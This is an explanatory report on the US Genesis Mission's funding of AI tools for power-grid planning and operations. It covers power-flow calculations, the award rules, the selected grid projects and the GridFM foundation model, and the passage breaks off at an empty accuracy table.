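# The Genesis Mission's funding of AI tools for the US power grid

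## How a power grid is run and why its calculations take so long

An executive order set up the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science and engineering with AI. On 22 July 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced the first 278 projects it had selected for the programme (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Some of them concern the electric grid. Larson (2026) names three uses for these in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*: managing grid operations, speeding up interconnection studies (the engineering studies required before a new power plant or large load can connect) and supporting operators in real time.

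Much of this work depends on one calculation, called power flow. A computer can do it once in a fraction of a second, but grid engineers would like to do it billions of times.

### Supply, demand and the wires between them

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The frequency of the alternating current shows how closely generation matches demand. In the United States the target is 60 cycles per second, or 60 Hz. Frequency falls when generation is below demand and rises when it is above. *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), gives an example in which a large generator fails in Kentucky, frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators across the whole region raise their output to fill the gap. If frequency drops very low, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers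 to keep the power on for the rest.

Power plants generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise this to between 100,000 and 765,000 volts for transmission, the long-distance part of the grid. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts losses in the line to a quarter because they grow with the square of the current. Near customers, substations lower the voltage again for distribution, the local network that reaches most homes at 120 and 240 volts.

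Power spreads over every available path, with more flowing where there is less opposition to the current. Operators therefore can't send it down a chosen line, and a change in one place shifts the flow on lines far away. Each line also has a thermal rating, which limits how much current it should carry. Current heats the metal and makes it stretch, so an overloaded line can sag into a tree.

North America has four large grids with only small ties between them: the Eastern, the Western, one that covers most of Texas, and Québec's. Several kinds of organisation share the work of running them. FERC counts about 101 balancing authorities in the United States, which match generation to demand in their own areas, and about 174 transmission operators, which look after lines and substations. Reliability coordinators oversee wider areas and have the highest authority; there are 13 in the Eastern grid,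 two in the Western and one in Texas. One organisation often fills several of these roles. PJM in the mid-Atlantic states and MISO in the Midwest are regional operators, which run the transmission system and the power market for many utilities at once. In much of the Southeast and the West, individual utilities still do the job themselves. "Grid operator" can mean any of these organisations, or the people on shift in their control rooms.

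### The control-room cycle

Control room work repeats in a loop that begins with measurement. Sensors send readings through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also carries commands back. At PJM, readings come from hundreds of thousands of points every four seconds, according to PJM's *Markets & Operations* page. Some readings are noisy, wrong or missing, so a program called the state estimator computes the set of voltages that best fits the available readings.

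Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. A contingency is the loss of equipment such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The software removes one item from the model, recalculates the flows, compares them with the limits, puts the item back and moves to the next. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a review of control-room practice from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes how the software sorts the results. A contingency is "harmful" if it would push equipment past 100% of its rating or voltage past its limits, and "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to between 95% and 100% of its rating.

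The last step is dispatch, the choice of which generators run and how hard. Operators use the cheapest generators that keep the grid within its limits, and they treat the harmful contingencies as constraints on that choice. They usually set the schedule hourly, with automatic adjustments in between. To correct a problem, they first try measures that cost nothing, such as switching in a capacitor to raise the voltage. Next they shift generation from cheaper plants to more expensive ones, and they disconnect customers only in an emergency. People still take most of these actions, often by telephone.

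The N-1 rule requires the grid to survive the loss of any single piece of equipment, so operators test how it would respond to failures that have not happened. After a loss, the remaining equipment must stay within its emergency ratings and stability limits. Operators then have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state where it could survive another loss.

The checks became compulsory after the blackout of August 2003, which began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada into New York and New England. The standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require a real-time assessment at least once every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues found that most utilities do one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to find a solution. A single run for a territory the size of the Western grid can cover more than 9,000 contingencies.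 Li, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2017) report that PJM evaluates about 6,000 contingencies a minute, but does not evaluate every contingency on its list every time.

These checks cover steady conditions before and after a failure. They assume that the grid moves safely from one state to the other, which is sometimes false, and studying the transition takes more computation. MISO (2020) ran its voltage-stability study about every six minutes and its transient-stability study, which follows the swings of generators after a disturbance, about every 15 minutes. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation, which follows voltage and current waveforms in steps of microseconds, is slower still.

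### The power-flow equations

Power flow is the calculation of the voltages and line flows that result from a given pattern of generation and demand. Engineers draw the network as a set of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. They also track two kinds of power. Real power does the work. Reactive power sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines, and where it runs short the voltage drops. At every bus $i$, what generators and loads put in or take out has to equal what leaves along the lines:

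$$P_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} |V_i||V_k|\left(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik} + B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik}\right)$$

$$Q_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} |V_i||V_k|\left(G_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik} - B_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of buses, and $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the net real and reactive power at bus $i$, generation minus demand. $|V_i|$ is the size of the voltage at bus $i$ in "per unit", where 1.0 is the nominal value. The angle $\theta_i$ gives the timing of the voltage wave at bus $i$, and $\theta_{ik} = \theta_i - \theta_k$ is how far that wave is ahead of the one at bus $k$. $G_{ik}$ and $B_{ik}$ are the real and imaginary parts of an entry in the admittance matrix, a table of how readily current passes between each pair of buses. They are calculated from the lines' resistance and reactance (the opposition to alternating current from a line's magnetic field). Both are zero for two different buses with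 no line between them.

Each bus therefore has four quantities, $P$, $Q$, $|V|$ and $\theta$, but only two equations, so the engineer has to fix two of the quantities beforehand. Birchfield (2026) explains which two in *The Power Flow Problem*, a lecture at Texas A&M University. At a load bus, $P$ and $Q$ are known. At a generator bus, $P$ and $|V|$ are known, because the plant controls its output and its voltage. One large generator, the slack bus, has a fixed voltage and angle and supplies the remaining real power, which can't be set beforehand because the line losses are unknown until the problem is solved. At two equations per bus, a network of 10,000 buses has 20,000 equations.

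No formula gives the answer directly. The unknown voltages multiply one another, and the angles sit inside sines and cosines. The standard method, Newton-Raphson, works by repeated correction:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(\nu+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(\nu)} - \mathbf{J}^{-1}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}^{(\nu)})$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}^{(\nu)}$ holds the unknown voltages and angles after $\nu$ rounds, starting from a guess. The mismatch, $\mathbf{f}$, is the amount by which the equations fail to balance. The Jacobian, $\mathbf{J}$, is a matrix of slopes that shows how much each mismatch changes for a small change in each unknown. The computer repeats the step until the mismatch is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Birchfield shows how fast the method converges using a simple equation, $x - \sqrt{x} - 1 = 0$. Starting from a guess of 1, the method gives 3, then 2.6233, then 2.618035. After four rounds its error is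 about $6 \times 10^{-14}$, while plain repeated substitution is still off by 0.02.

*Power Flow Approximations* (Birchfield, 2026) explains that most of the computing time goes into building and factorising the Jacobian. The result also depends on the first guess. Even with two buses, some guesses lead to the normal solution and others to a second one at low voltage, and a hard case may not converge at all. Control room operators have to treat a contingency that fails to solve as a possible voltage collapse, so they usually call an engineer at once to find out whether the problem is in the grid or in the model.

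There is a much cheaper version. *GridForge* (2026), a paper on building synthetic grids, lists its three assumptions: resistance is negligible next to reactance, the angle differences are small, and every voltage is close to 1.0. The flow on the line from bus $i$ to bus $j$, with reactance $x_{ij}$, is then

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

with angles in radians and everything else in per unit. Engineers call this the DC approximation, although the grid it describes still runs on alternating current. It is linear, so the computer solves it in one pass without a guess.

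The DC form leaves out losses, reactive power and changes in voltage. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (2026) nonetheless describes it as perhaps one of the most widely used forms for optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest dispatch that respects the limits. A dispatch that works in the DC model may not satisfy the full equations. *Algorithms for Optimal AC Power Flow in the Presence of Renewable Sources* (2018) considers this weakness more important than the extra cost of a less than optimal answer.

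### A three-bus example

An example grid has three buses, with a line between each pair. Each line has a reactance of 0.1 per unit on a 100 MW base and is rated at 80 MW in both normal operation and emergencies. A generator at bus 1 supplies a 75 MW load at bus 3, and bus 2 has neither generation nor load.

Power can flow from bus 1 to bus 3 directly or through bus 2. The route through bus 2 has twice the reactance, so it carries half as much power. In the DC equations, with $\theta_1 = 0$, balancing the power at buses 2 and 3 gives $\theta_2 = -0.025$ and $\theta_3 = -0.05$ radians. The direct line carries $0.05/0.1 = 0.50$ per unit, or 50 MW, and the route through bus 2 carries 25 MW. If the direct line fails, all 75 MW flow through bus 2, which is within the 80 MW rating, so the grid meets the N-1 rule.

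Now a data centre that draws 15 MW connects at bus 3. The load there rises to 90 MW, with 60 MW flowing on the direct line and 30 MW through bus 2. No line is near its limit. But if the direct line fails, the lines through bus 2 must carry all 90 MW, which is 10 MW more than they can take. If either of those two lines fails, the direct line is overloaded by the same amount. So the connection breaks the N-1 rule, though the intact network could carry up to 120 MW to bus 3. Under the rule the limit is 80 MW, which leaves the data centre 5 MW unless somebody pays for a stronger line or the data centre agrees to switch off when a line fails. Much of an interconnection study consists of checking for such overloads on a network with thousands of buses.

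Unlike the DC version, the full equations show how voltage changes. Suppose the load at bus 3 also draws 30 MVAr of reactive power and the generator holds the voltage at bus 1 at 1.0. The voltage at bus 3 is then about 0.98 with all lines in service and about 0.91 with the direct line out. In the DC model it is 1.0 in both cases, by assumption.

Operators also estimate the effect of a line failure in their heads. Anderson and colleagues describe a training model with three parallel lines between two substations, one of them out of service and the other two each at 70% of their limit. If one of those two failed, an operator would add 70 and 70 and expect the remaining line to be overloaded by 40%. The contingency software calculated an overload of 34.8%.

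### How the cases multiply

The three-bus example had three line failures to check at one level of demand. To find out whether a real grid will hold up, a planner has to repeat the checks for other hours, weather and demand forecasts, which multiplies the number of cases. The contingency count in the table is the Western grid's, rounded down. The 30 weather years and five demand forecasts are round numbers chosen for illustration.

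| What varies | Number of values | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| Contingencies | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Hours in a year | 8,760 | 78.8 million |
| Weather years | 30 | 2.4 billion |
| Demand forecasts | 5 | 11.8 billion |

At PJM's pace of 6,000 contingencies a minute, the calculations in the last line would take nearly four years. They cover only one version of the network, and must be repeated for each new plant, data centre or proposed power line. Checking double failures multiplies the work further, because 9,000 items make about 40 million pairs.

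Conventional software can run much faster on bigger machines. PNNL's *Achievements* page for a project that began in 2012 reports that a million double-failure cases on the Western grid were solved in half a minute on 10,240 processor cores. That is about 0.3 seconds of one core's time per case, and the same machine would take about four days to solve the 11.8 billion cases. Few utilities can devote such a machine to each question, but the figure is useful for checking claims about speed, because an AI tool can look very fast when compared with a solver on a desktop computer.

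In practice, planners simulate only a few scenarios, such as the hour of highest summer demand. Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told DOE's Genesis Mission summit in July 2026 that the plausible conditions run into the billions and that "today we only analyze a few, which is crazy". Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit* adds that the usual simulations solve each scenario separately, starting from the beginning every time. Hamann has an interest in the matter because he founded a group that develops AI models for the grid. But starting over does waste computation, since 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. on the same July day are nearly the same problem and the solver makes no use of the similarity. It is harder to say how much harm comes from simulating so few scenarios. If planners choose them well, they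 would learn nothing new from most of the others.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is trained to approximate the output of a slower physics simulation. To make one for power flow, a team draws up many cases with different demand, generation and equipment out of service, and solves each with conventional software. Each solved case becomes a training example, with the conditions as input and the resulting voltages and flows as output. The model, usually a neural network, starts with arbitrary internal numbers, so its first estimates are poor. A training program measures the error on a batch of examples, adjusts the numbers to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The team then tests the model on cases left out of the training. If the errors are small enough, the team can use the model to estimate the result for a new case without iteration.

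A surrogate model still requires slow computation, but the team does it once, up front. This saves time only if the model is then used on far more cases than it took to train. *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, a page from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (DOE documents have used "super intelligence" for AI since autumn 2026), proposes surrogates mainly for screening. The model screens many scenarios for voltage, equipment loading or stability margin, while detailed simulation and human review remain part of the process.

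Newton-Raphson stops when the mismatch is below the tolerance, so its answer is shown to satisfy the equations to within that tolerance. A surrogate's estimate comes without this check. To check it, someone has to put it back into the equations and calculate the mismatch. Small errors also matter most near a limit. On the three-bus grid, an estimate 3 MW too low would give 79 MW instead of 82 MW and miss a violation.

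Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s. Anderson and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, when few if any of these methods had reached utility control rooms, and attributed this to the grid's constantly changing layout. Each time an operator opens or closes a line, the admittance matrix changes, and a model trained on the old layout may be wrong about the new one.

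## How the awards work and which grid projects were chosen

The Genesis Mission is funding a new attempt to bring AI into grid planning and control rooms, mostly through small projects. A Phase I award gives a team $500,000 to $750,000 and nine months to find out whether its idea deserves more money. A Phase II award is usually $6 million or more over three years. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York has a $14.2 million Phase II award for a grid foundation model.

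### From the executive order to 297 projects

Executive Order 14363 launched the programme in November 2025. In December DOE committed more than $320 million to start building a shared computing platform, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). On 12 February 2026 the department published 26 science and technology challenges, one of which is titled "Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy". Others concern nuclear data, particle accelerators and the design of new materials.

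On 17 March DOE invited research teams to apply for a total of $293.76 million. It amended the rules three times in April and moved the deadline from 28 April to 1 May. More than 5,000 applications arrived, according to UT Austin's *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science 'Genesis Mission' Awards Funding*. On 22 July DOE announced that it had chosen 278 of them, about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four.

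Brookhaven's grid award followed around the end of August. On 8 October the Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 Phase II awards, worth $159 million together, and six Phase I awards. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297. The July and October batches add up to 296, so the total is correct if Brookhaven's award is the remaining one.

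| Announcement | Phase I awards | Larger awards | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 277 | 1 | 278 |
| Around the end of August | 0 | 1 | 279 |
| 8 October | 6 | 12 | 297 |

All but one of the July winners would receive Phase I money, according to a report in the journal *Science* that Agarwal quotes in *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE's First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*. The exception is presumably a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy, the largest of the 278 projects.

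At least ten of October's 12 Phase II awards are for subjects other than the grid. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures, a shared AI system for particle accelerators, and a framework for rewriting scientific software, which PNNL lists among its projects. MAESTRO, a project led from the University of California, Irvine, is the closest to electricity supply and deals with underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

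These counts are of projects selected for award negotiations. In its July release, the Department of Energy (DOE) said selection is "not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding". DOE may end negotiations and withdraw a selection for any reason. To save time, it drew up fast-track contracts whose terms it prefers not to negotiate. A team may insist on negotiating, but it will wait longer for its money. A week after the announcement, MIT (2026) still described its projects' funding as pending.

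### What DOE wants for the grid

The Department of Energy's March request for applications sets two targets for the grid challenge: making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving the cost and reliability of electricity by "at least 10%". DOE was more cautious in February, when its *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) put the gain in cost and reliability at "up to 10 percent". A 2% cut in costs would fit that wording but fall far short of the March target.

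Neither version gives a baseline. At the promised speed, an engineering study that now takes 200 days would take two to ten days, but DOE does not specify which decisions it means, or whether the time includes data requests and reviews as well as the calculation. Reliability is also loosely defined, since a tool could reduce the number of outages by 10% without making them shorter, or the reverse. The targets describe the challenge as a whole, so it would be unfair to hold any one nine-month project to them.

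DOE divided the challenge into three focus areas. One of them, *grid modelling and analysis*, is for planners. DOE wants a foundation model of the whole power system, trained on network layouts, live operating data, market data, environmental conditions and past events. It also wants "copilots", AI agents that set up a study in ordinary power-flow software, run it and interpret the results. Projects in this area should measure how uncertain their answers are.

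*Grid operations optimisation* covers tools for the control room. They should monitor live data from the grid and from the computer networks that control its equipment, detect anomalies, and recommend actions on dispatch, control settings and risks. DOE requires the tools to be transparent enough for operators to understand and check their recommendations.

*Uncertainty quantification* is closer to basic research. Teams investigate where errors come from in the models used to plan and operate the grid, and whether AI makes those errors larger or smaller. DOE gives the example of federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. They can protect the data further by adding random noise, a technique called differential privacy, but the noise makes the model less exact. DOE wants to know how much this affects the final answer.

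The modelling and operations areas have two extra conditions. Each team must include a US utility, cooperative, regional operator or similar organisation that can supply real data, and at least 20% of the work must be demonstration. DOE reasons that utilities have the data but avoid risk and have little capacity to develop new technology, while suppliers have the technology but may lack realistic places to test it. The conditions are sensible because the changing layout of real grids has held back earlier AI methods.

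### Nine months to make a case

A Phase I team has to build a working process that includes AI and measure what the AI adds. DOE accepts several kinds of evidence, such as better predictions, a faster process, or signs that the results improve with more data or computing power. A grid team could therefore succeed by demonstrating a large speed-up on a utility's data, even if no operator relies on the tool.

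Each Phase I team faces a go/no-go review after six months, which it can ask to postpone by up to three months. Passing only makes the team eligible for Phase II. The Department of Energy expects to choose "only a small fraction" of Phase I teams for the larger awards, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). The other projects end, but their work may continue within a Phase II team, which can combine several Phase I teams, drop members and add new ones.

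DOE describes Phase II as three to five times the yearly effort of Phase I, which works out to between $6 million and $15 million over three years. The low figure is based on a Phase I award of $500,000 for nine months, or about $667,000 a year, and the high figure on an award of $750,000 for nine months, or $1 million a year. DOE allows budgets outside this range where a project justifies them, and it may review projects halfway through.

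Phase II proposals that build on this year's Phase I awards are due on 17 December 2026, before any of those Phase I projects can have its go/no-go review. The review can come no earlier than six months after an award begins, so even a project that started on the day of the July announcement could not be reviewed until 22 January 2027, five weeks after the deadline. A team that applies on time will have less than five months of results. Teams can apply later, but DOE reserves the right to decline late applications without reading them. DOE also plans a second competition in fiscal year 2027, with new Phase I and Phase II awards.

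A team that believed it had already met the goals of Phase I could apply directly for Phase II if it supplied preliminary results showing that AI sped up or improved the work. Brookhaven took this route, which was open in all three grid focus areas. DOE closed the route for the year in 12 other focus areas, including one on making data centres' demand for power more flexible.

### Partners and cost sharing

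A Phase I team needs partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, industry, and universities or nonprofits. A Phase II team must include both a national laboratory and a company. A partner counts even if it takes no federal money, as long as it contributes ideas to the research. Utilities can therefore join a project without becoming DOE contractors. No institution may lead more than one application per focus area, which limits each to leading three under the grid challenge.

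Companies must cover at least 20% of the cost of their own research. If a company's part of a project costs $100,000, the team must find $20,000 outside the federal government, and DOE pays up to $80,000. Universities and nonprofits generally don't have to contribute to research costs. DOE also expects the companies on a team to take, in total, no more than about a fifth of the money requested.

Demonstration costs the partners more. The slides for DOE's April webinar, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), put the non-federal share at 50% for every type of organisation. If demonstration takes up the minimum fifth of a $750,000 grid project, it costs $150,000, and the team has to raise $75,000 of that from non-federal sources. Staff time and other in-kind contributions can count, so a utility could cover its share with engineers' hours. That is easier for a large utility than for a rural cooperative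 with only a few engineers, which may most need help with its studies.

### The grid projects

The table lists the grid projects named in announcements by national laboratories, universities and one of DOE's research programmes. Other teams may also hold grid awards. The table lists PNNL as a participant rather than the lead on two projects because another institution may be leading them.

| Project | Lead institution | Purpose | Phase |
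|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Models for the Electric Grid (GridFM) | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Simulate scenarios for adding new loads | II |
| AI-Powered Frameworks to Enhance Grid Resilience Under High-Dimensional Uncertainties | Arizona State University | Make the grid more resilient when many conditions are uncertain | I |
| Uncertainty Quantification for Grid Planning and Operations with Multi-Sector Feedback | PNNL takes part | Measure uncertainty when the grid and other sectors affect each other | I |
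| Accelerating Electromagnetic Transient Analysis | PNNL takes part | Speed up EMT simulation as demand grows | I |
| An Autonomous Framework for Adversarial Robustness and Resilience of AI Models in Power Grids | University of Arkansas | Detect and resist attacks on AI used in grid operations | I |
| A Physically Informed Neural Network for Power-Grid Resilience to Extreme Wind Events | University of Kentucky | Prepare the grid for extreme wind | I |
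| Alaska utility optimisation | National Laboratory of the Rockies | Improve the running of utilities in Alaska | I |

GridFM is by far the largest of the grid projects. DOE's Office of Electricity administers the $14.2 million award, of which Brookhaven keeps $3.9 million and distributes the rest, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. Hendrik Hamann, who told the July summit that planners analyse far too few scenarios, leads the project, which aims to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. The 26 collaborators include NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM Research and GE Vernova's research arm, but the utilities may prove more important. Con Edison, National Grid, Alabama Power, the New York Power Authority, the Long Island Power Authority, Great River Energy and New York's grid operator are all members.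 They know what real networks look like and can tell when a model's answer makes no sense.

*The Genesis Mission* (2026), an August summary from DOE's Biological and Environmental Research programme, covers 58 projects. The Arizona State project is the only one selected under the grid challenge. Karen Fisher-Vanden leads it, with colleagues from Pennsylvania State University, the University of California, San Diego, and two national laboratories. ASU (2026) expects the team to develop practical tools with grid operators. The summary also includes the Kentucky project on extreme wind, but under a separate challenge on fluid flow, so a count of grid projects by challenge alone would miss it.

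Unlike the other projects, the Arkansas project examines how an attacker might fool AI on the grid, on the assumption that AI already detects faults and classifies events there. The University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* gives the project's award as $750,000, the Phase I maximum. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (2026) names the Alaska project in the title of its announcement of 12 Phase I awards.

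The table omits some related projects because they are not tools for running or planning the grid. Agarwal mentions one at the University of Utah on the electricity demand of AI data centres, and PNNL lists another on cooling them. Both could reduce the load on the grid.

Grid work appears to be a small part of the Genesis Mission. Three of the 45 Phase I projects on PNNL's list are about the grid, as are two of the 37 in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026). If the same proportions held for all 283 Phase I awards, roughly 15 to 20 would be grid projects. This estimate is crude because the two laboratories' projects are not a random sample and PNNL does more grid research than most laboratories. DOE's July announcement singled out nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and fusion, and did not mention the grid.

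### What the computing platform offers

Besides money, the teams get access to the Genesis Mission Platform. It offers AI models and software from industry partners, frameworks for building AI agents, and high-performance computers at the national laboratories and elsewhere. DOE has been building the platform since before it chose the projects. Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, a copy of the request for applications, describes two core components of the platform.

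The American Science Cloud is a shared environment for scientific computing, data and analysis. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helps run it, describes it as a secure cloud that links DOE's computers, experimental facilities and data. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, prepares scientific data for training and builds foundation models meant to keep improving themselves. Research teams can adapt these general models to the needs of their own fields.

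For a grid team, the computers may matter more than the ready-made models. Buying the computing time to produce a surrogate's training cases could use up a good part of a $500,000 award. DOE does not guarantee the computing time a project needs, but it expects the laboratories or private partners to have some available. In April it made the availability of computing one of the factors in choosing projects.

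In return, the teams should put their data and models on the platform where practical, with descriptions that let other authorised users find and reuse them. In principle, a team studying data centres could then start from another team's grid model instead of training its own. Utilities may be reluctant to share detailed network models, because these show which equipment an attacker should target. The rule partly allows for this by letting DOE limit access.

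The Genesis Mission Consortium, a public-private body that DOE announced on 6 February, also supports the programme. Its members intend to contribute computing power, expertise and "AI tokens", in effect credits for using commercial AI models. Research teams do not have to join the consortium to win an award.

### Where the money comes from

July's 277 Phase I awards total $139 million to $208 million, and October's six raise the range to $142 million to $212 million. Adding the nuclear project, GridFM and October's Phase II awards brings the total for all 297 projects to roughly $375 million to $445 million, assuming every selection leads to an award.

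That is well above the $293.76 million in the request for applications, most likely because the original sum covers money from past and current budgets, while the larger projects run for three years. DOE warns that funding in future years depends on Congress, so GridFM's later instalments may be less certain than the headline figure suggests, as may further funding for any Phase I team hoping to advance.

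The seven projects in the table account for about $17 million to $19 million, or between 4% and 5% of the total. GridFM receives at least three times as much as the other six combined. Most of the money for the grid therefore goes to one approach, the foundation model, while EMT simulation, planning under uncertainty and protection against attacks each receive well under $2 million.

It is hard to establish whether the programme adds to federal research or diverts money from other work. Some of the money is new, because DOE cites a tax and spending law of July 2025 among its sources of authority for the programme. The rest comes from ordinary appropriations, and the offices seem to be paying that part from their own budgets. In April DOE removed two offices from several topics because they had no funds to contribute. If an office's budget stays the same, its Genesis spending has to come out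 of other work, which for the Office of Electricity could mean grid research without AI. DOE's request gives one combined sum, so it doesn't show how much each office gave up.

On 22 July the White House put total Genesis commitments across the government at more than $5 billion, with contributions from over 15 federal agencies. These include datasets and the use of research facilities as well as grants. Agarwal, who works for an association of research universities, many of which have Genesis awards, writes that the source of the $5 billion is unclear.

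## Grid foundation models that replace repeated power-flow calculations

Most of the Genesis Mission's grid money goes to GridFM, a project that aims to replace billions of separate power-flow calculations with estimates from a foundation model. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to several tasks. GridFM is trained on solved power flows from many grids, and its tasks all rest on the same equations. The current model is fast, but on large grids its errors are about as big as those of the DC approximation, and on an unfamiliar grid they are bigger until it is trained further.

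### The project and its software

The $14.2 million award runs for three years, and $10.3 million of it goes to Brookhaven National Laboratory's collaborators. The collaborators include MIT, Cornell, the University of Illinois, Amazon Web Services and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, as well as the utilities and technology companies named earlier.

GridFM is also the name of a wider open-source effort that the Linux Foundation's energy branch helps manage. Its two main packages are free to use and modify. The gridfm-datakit package generates training cases, and gridfm-graphkit trains and tests models. A utility can run both on its own computers without sending a sensitive network model to anyone.

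*GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's current model. The team is from IBM Research, Hydro-Québec, ETH Zurich and Brookhaven, and includes Hendrik Hamann, who leads the Genesis project. The paper came out in August 2026 and acknowledges a different DOE award, so the Genesis project builds on these results but did not produce them.

### Generating the training cases

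A model of this kind needs hundreds of thousands of solved cases, and utilities rarely publish theirs. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2025), in *gridfm-datakit-v1*, explain how to make them from a description of a network. The program first varies the demand at every bus:

$$\tilde{p}_{i,t} = p_i \cdot r_t \cdot \epsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $p_i$ is the normal demand at bus $i$. The factor $r_t$ comes from a real record of total demand, such as Texas's hourly load. It is the same for every bus at time $t$, so demand rises and falls across the grid at once, as it does on a hot afternoon. The factor $\epsilon_{i,t}$ is random noise for each bus, typically between 0.8 and 1.2. A bus that normally draws 50 MW would draw 49.5 MW when $r_t$ is 0.9 and its noise factor is 1.1. Reactive demand follows the same formula with its own noise.

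The program also changes the resistance and reactance of the lines, and shuffles the generators' costs so that a cheap plant in one case can be expensive in another. A conventional solver then finds the cheapest dispatch for the intact grid. Next, the program removes one or more lines, transformers or generators and solves the power flow again without changing the dispatch. This overloads lines in some cases, which a contingency screen has to identify. In one dataset the developers examined, 79% of the cases had at least one overloaded line, although only 1.2% of all lines were overloaded.

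Computing about 200,000 power-flow cases took 6.4 core-hours for a 118-bus grid, 248 for a 2,000-bus grid and 1,384 for a 10,000-bus grid. An 84-core server could finish the 10,000-bus cases in under 17 hours.

The recipe removes equipment but never adds any, and it multiplies existing demand, so a bus with no load stays at zero in every case. Both limits matter for planning. On the three-bus grid described earlier, for example, no training case would put a data centre at bus 2.

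### From masked values to a solved grid

GENCO represents the grid as a graph whose nodes are buses and generators and whose edges are lines and transformers. Each node and edge carries data, such as demand at a bus or the reactance and rating of a line. One model can therefore process grids of different sizes and represent an outage as a missing edge.

Training works by masking and reconstruction. The program hides some of the values in a solved case, the model estimates them, and the program compares the estimates with the hidden values. *Accelerating Quasi-Static Time Series Simulations with Foundation Models* (2024), an early GridFM paper, points out that this can amount to solving the power-flow equations. A power-flow problem specifies two of the four quantities at each bus, so when the program hides the other two, the model has to solve for them. Hiding different quantities trains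 the model on a different task.

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power flow | Demand, generator output, voltages at generator buses | Remaining voltages and angles, reactive output |
| Optimal power flow | Demand, generator costs and limits | Cheapest generator output, voltages and angles |
| State estimation | Noisy readings from some of the sensors | Voltages and angles at every bus |

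Contingency screening needs no mask of its own, because it is power flow with edges removed.

GENCO fills in the hidden values over a fixed number of correction steps. Each step has four parts:

1. Every bus and generator gathers information from the nodes connected to it, with weights that depend on the properties of the lines.
2. A small neural network turns this information into a voltage and an angle for each bus.
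3. The ordinary power-flow formulas convert the voltages and angles into line flows.
4. The program adds up the flows at each bus, compares them with generation minus demand, and passes the mismatch to the next step.

Suppose a step on the three-bus grid gives the correct angle of −0.025 radians at bus 2, but gives −0.048 instead of −0.05 at bus 3. The formulas then give 48 MW on the direct line and 23 MW on the line from bus 2. Bus 3 receives 71 MW but draws 75, and bus 2 receives 25 MW but passes on only 23. The next step can use these mismatches of 4 MW at bus 3 and 2 MW at bus 2.

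During training, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a total penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(x^{N}, x^{*}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda^{N-i}\, r_i$$

The first term measures how far the final estimate after $N$ steps, $x^N$, is from the conventional solver's answer, $x^*$. The second penalizes violations of the power-flow equations, where $r_i$ is the average mismatch per bus after step $i$. Because $\lambda$ is less than 1, later steps get more weight. With four steps and $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights would be 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

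Like Newton-Raphson, the procedure uses the mismatch to correct a guess. But GENCO uses trained parameters where Newton-Raphson uses the Jacobian, and it stops after its last step even if the mismatch is still large. The penalty makes a large mismatch less likely but does not rule it out.

Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on other grids and trains it further, in the same way, on cases from one grid. GENCO comes in three sizes, from 1.3 million to 20.1 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

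### Accuracy on familiar grids

Until recently, each team tested its model on its own data. *PFΔ* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark, built at MIT, with 859,800 solved cases on six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses. It includes cases close to the maximum load a grid can carry, where even conventional solvers struggle. The benchmark scores a model by putting its answer back into the power-flow equations and measuring the mismatch, so a model gets no credit for an answer that only resembles the correct one.

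The table gives the average mismatch per bus on the 118-bus grid, converted to MVA, a unit that combines real and reactive power. The average bus handles about 95 MVA with the grid intact.

| Method | Intact grid | One outage | Two outages | Close to maximum load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
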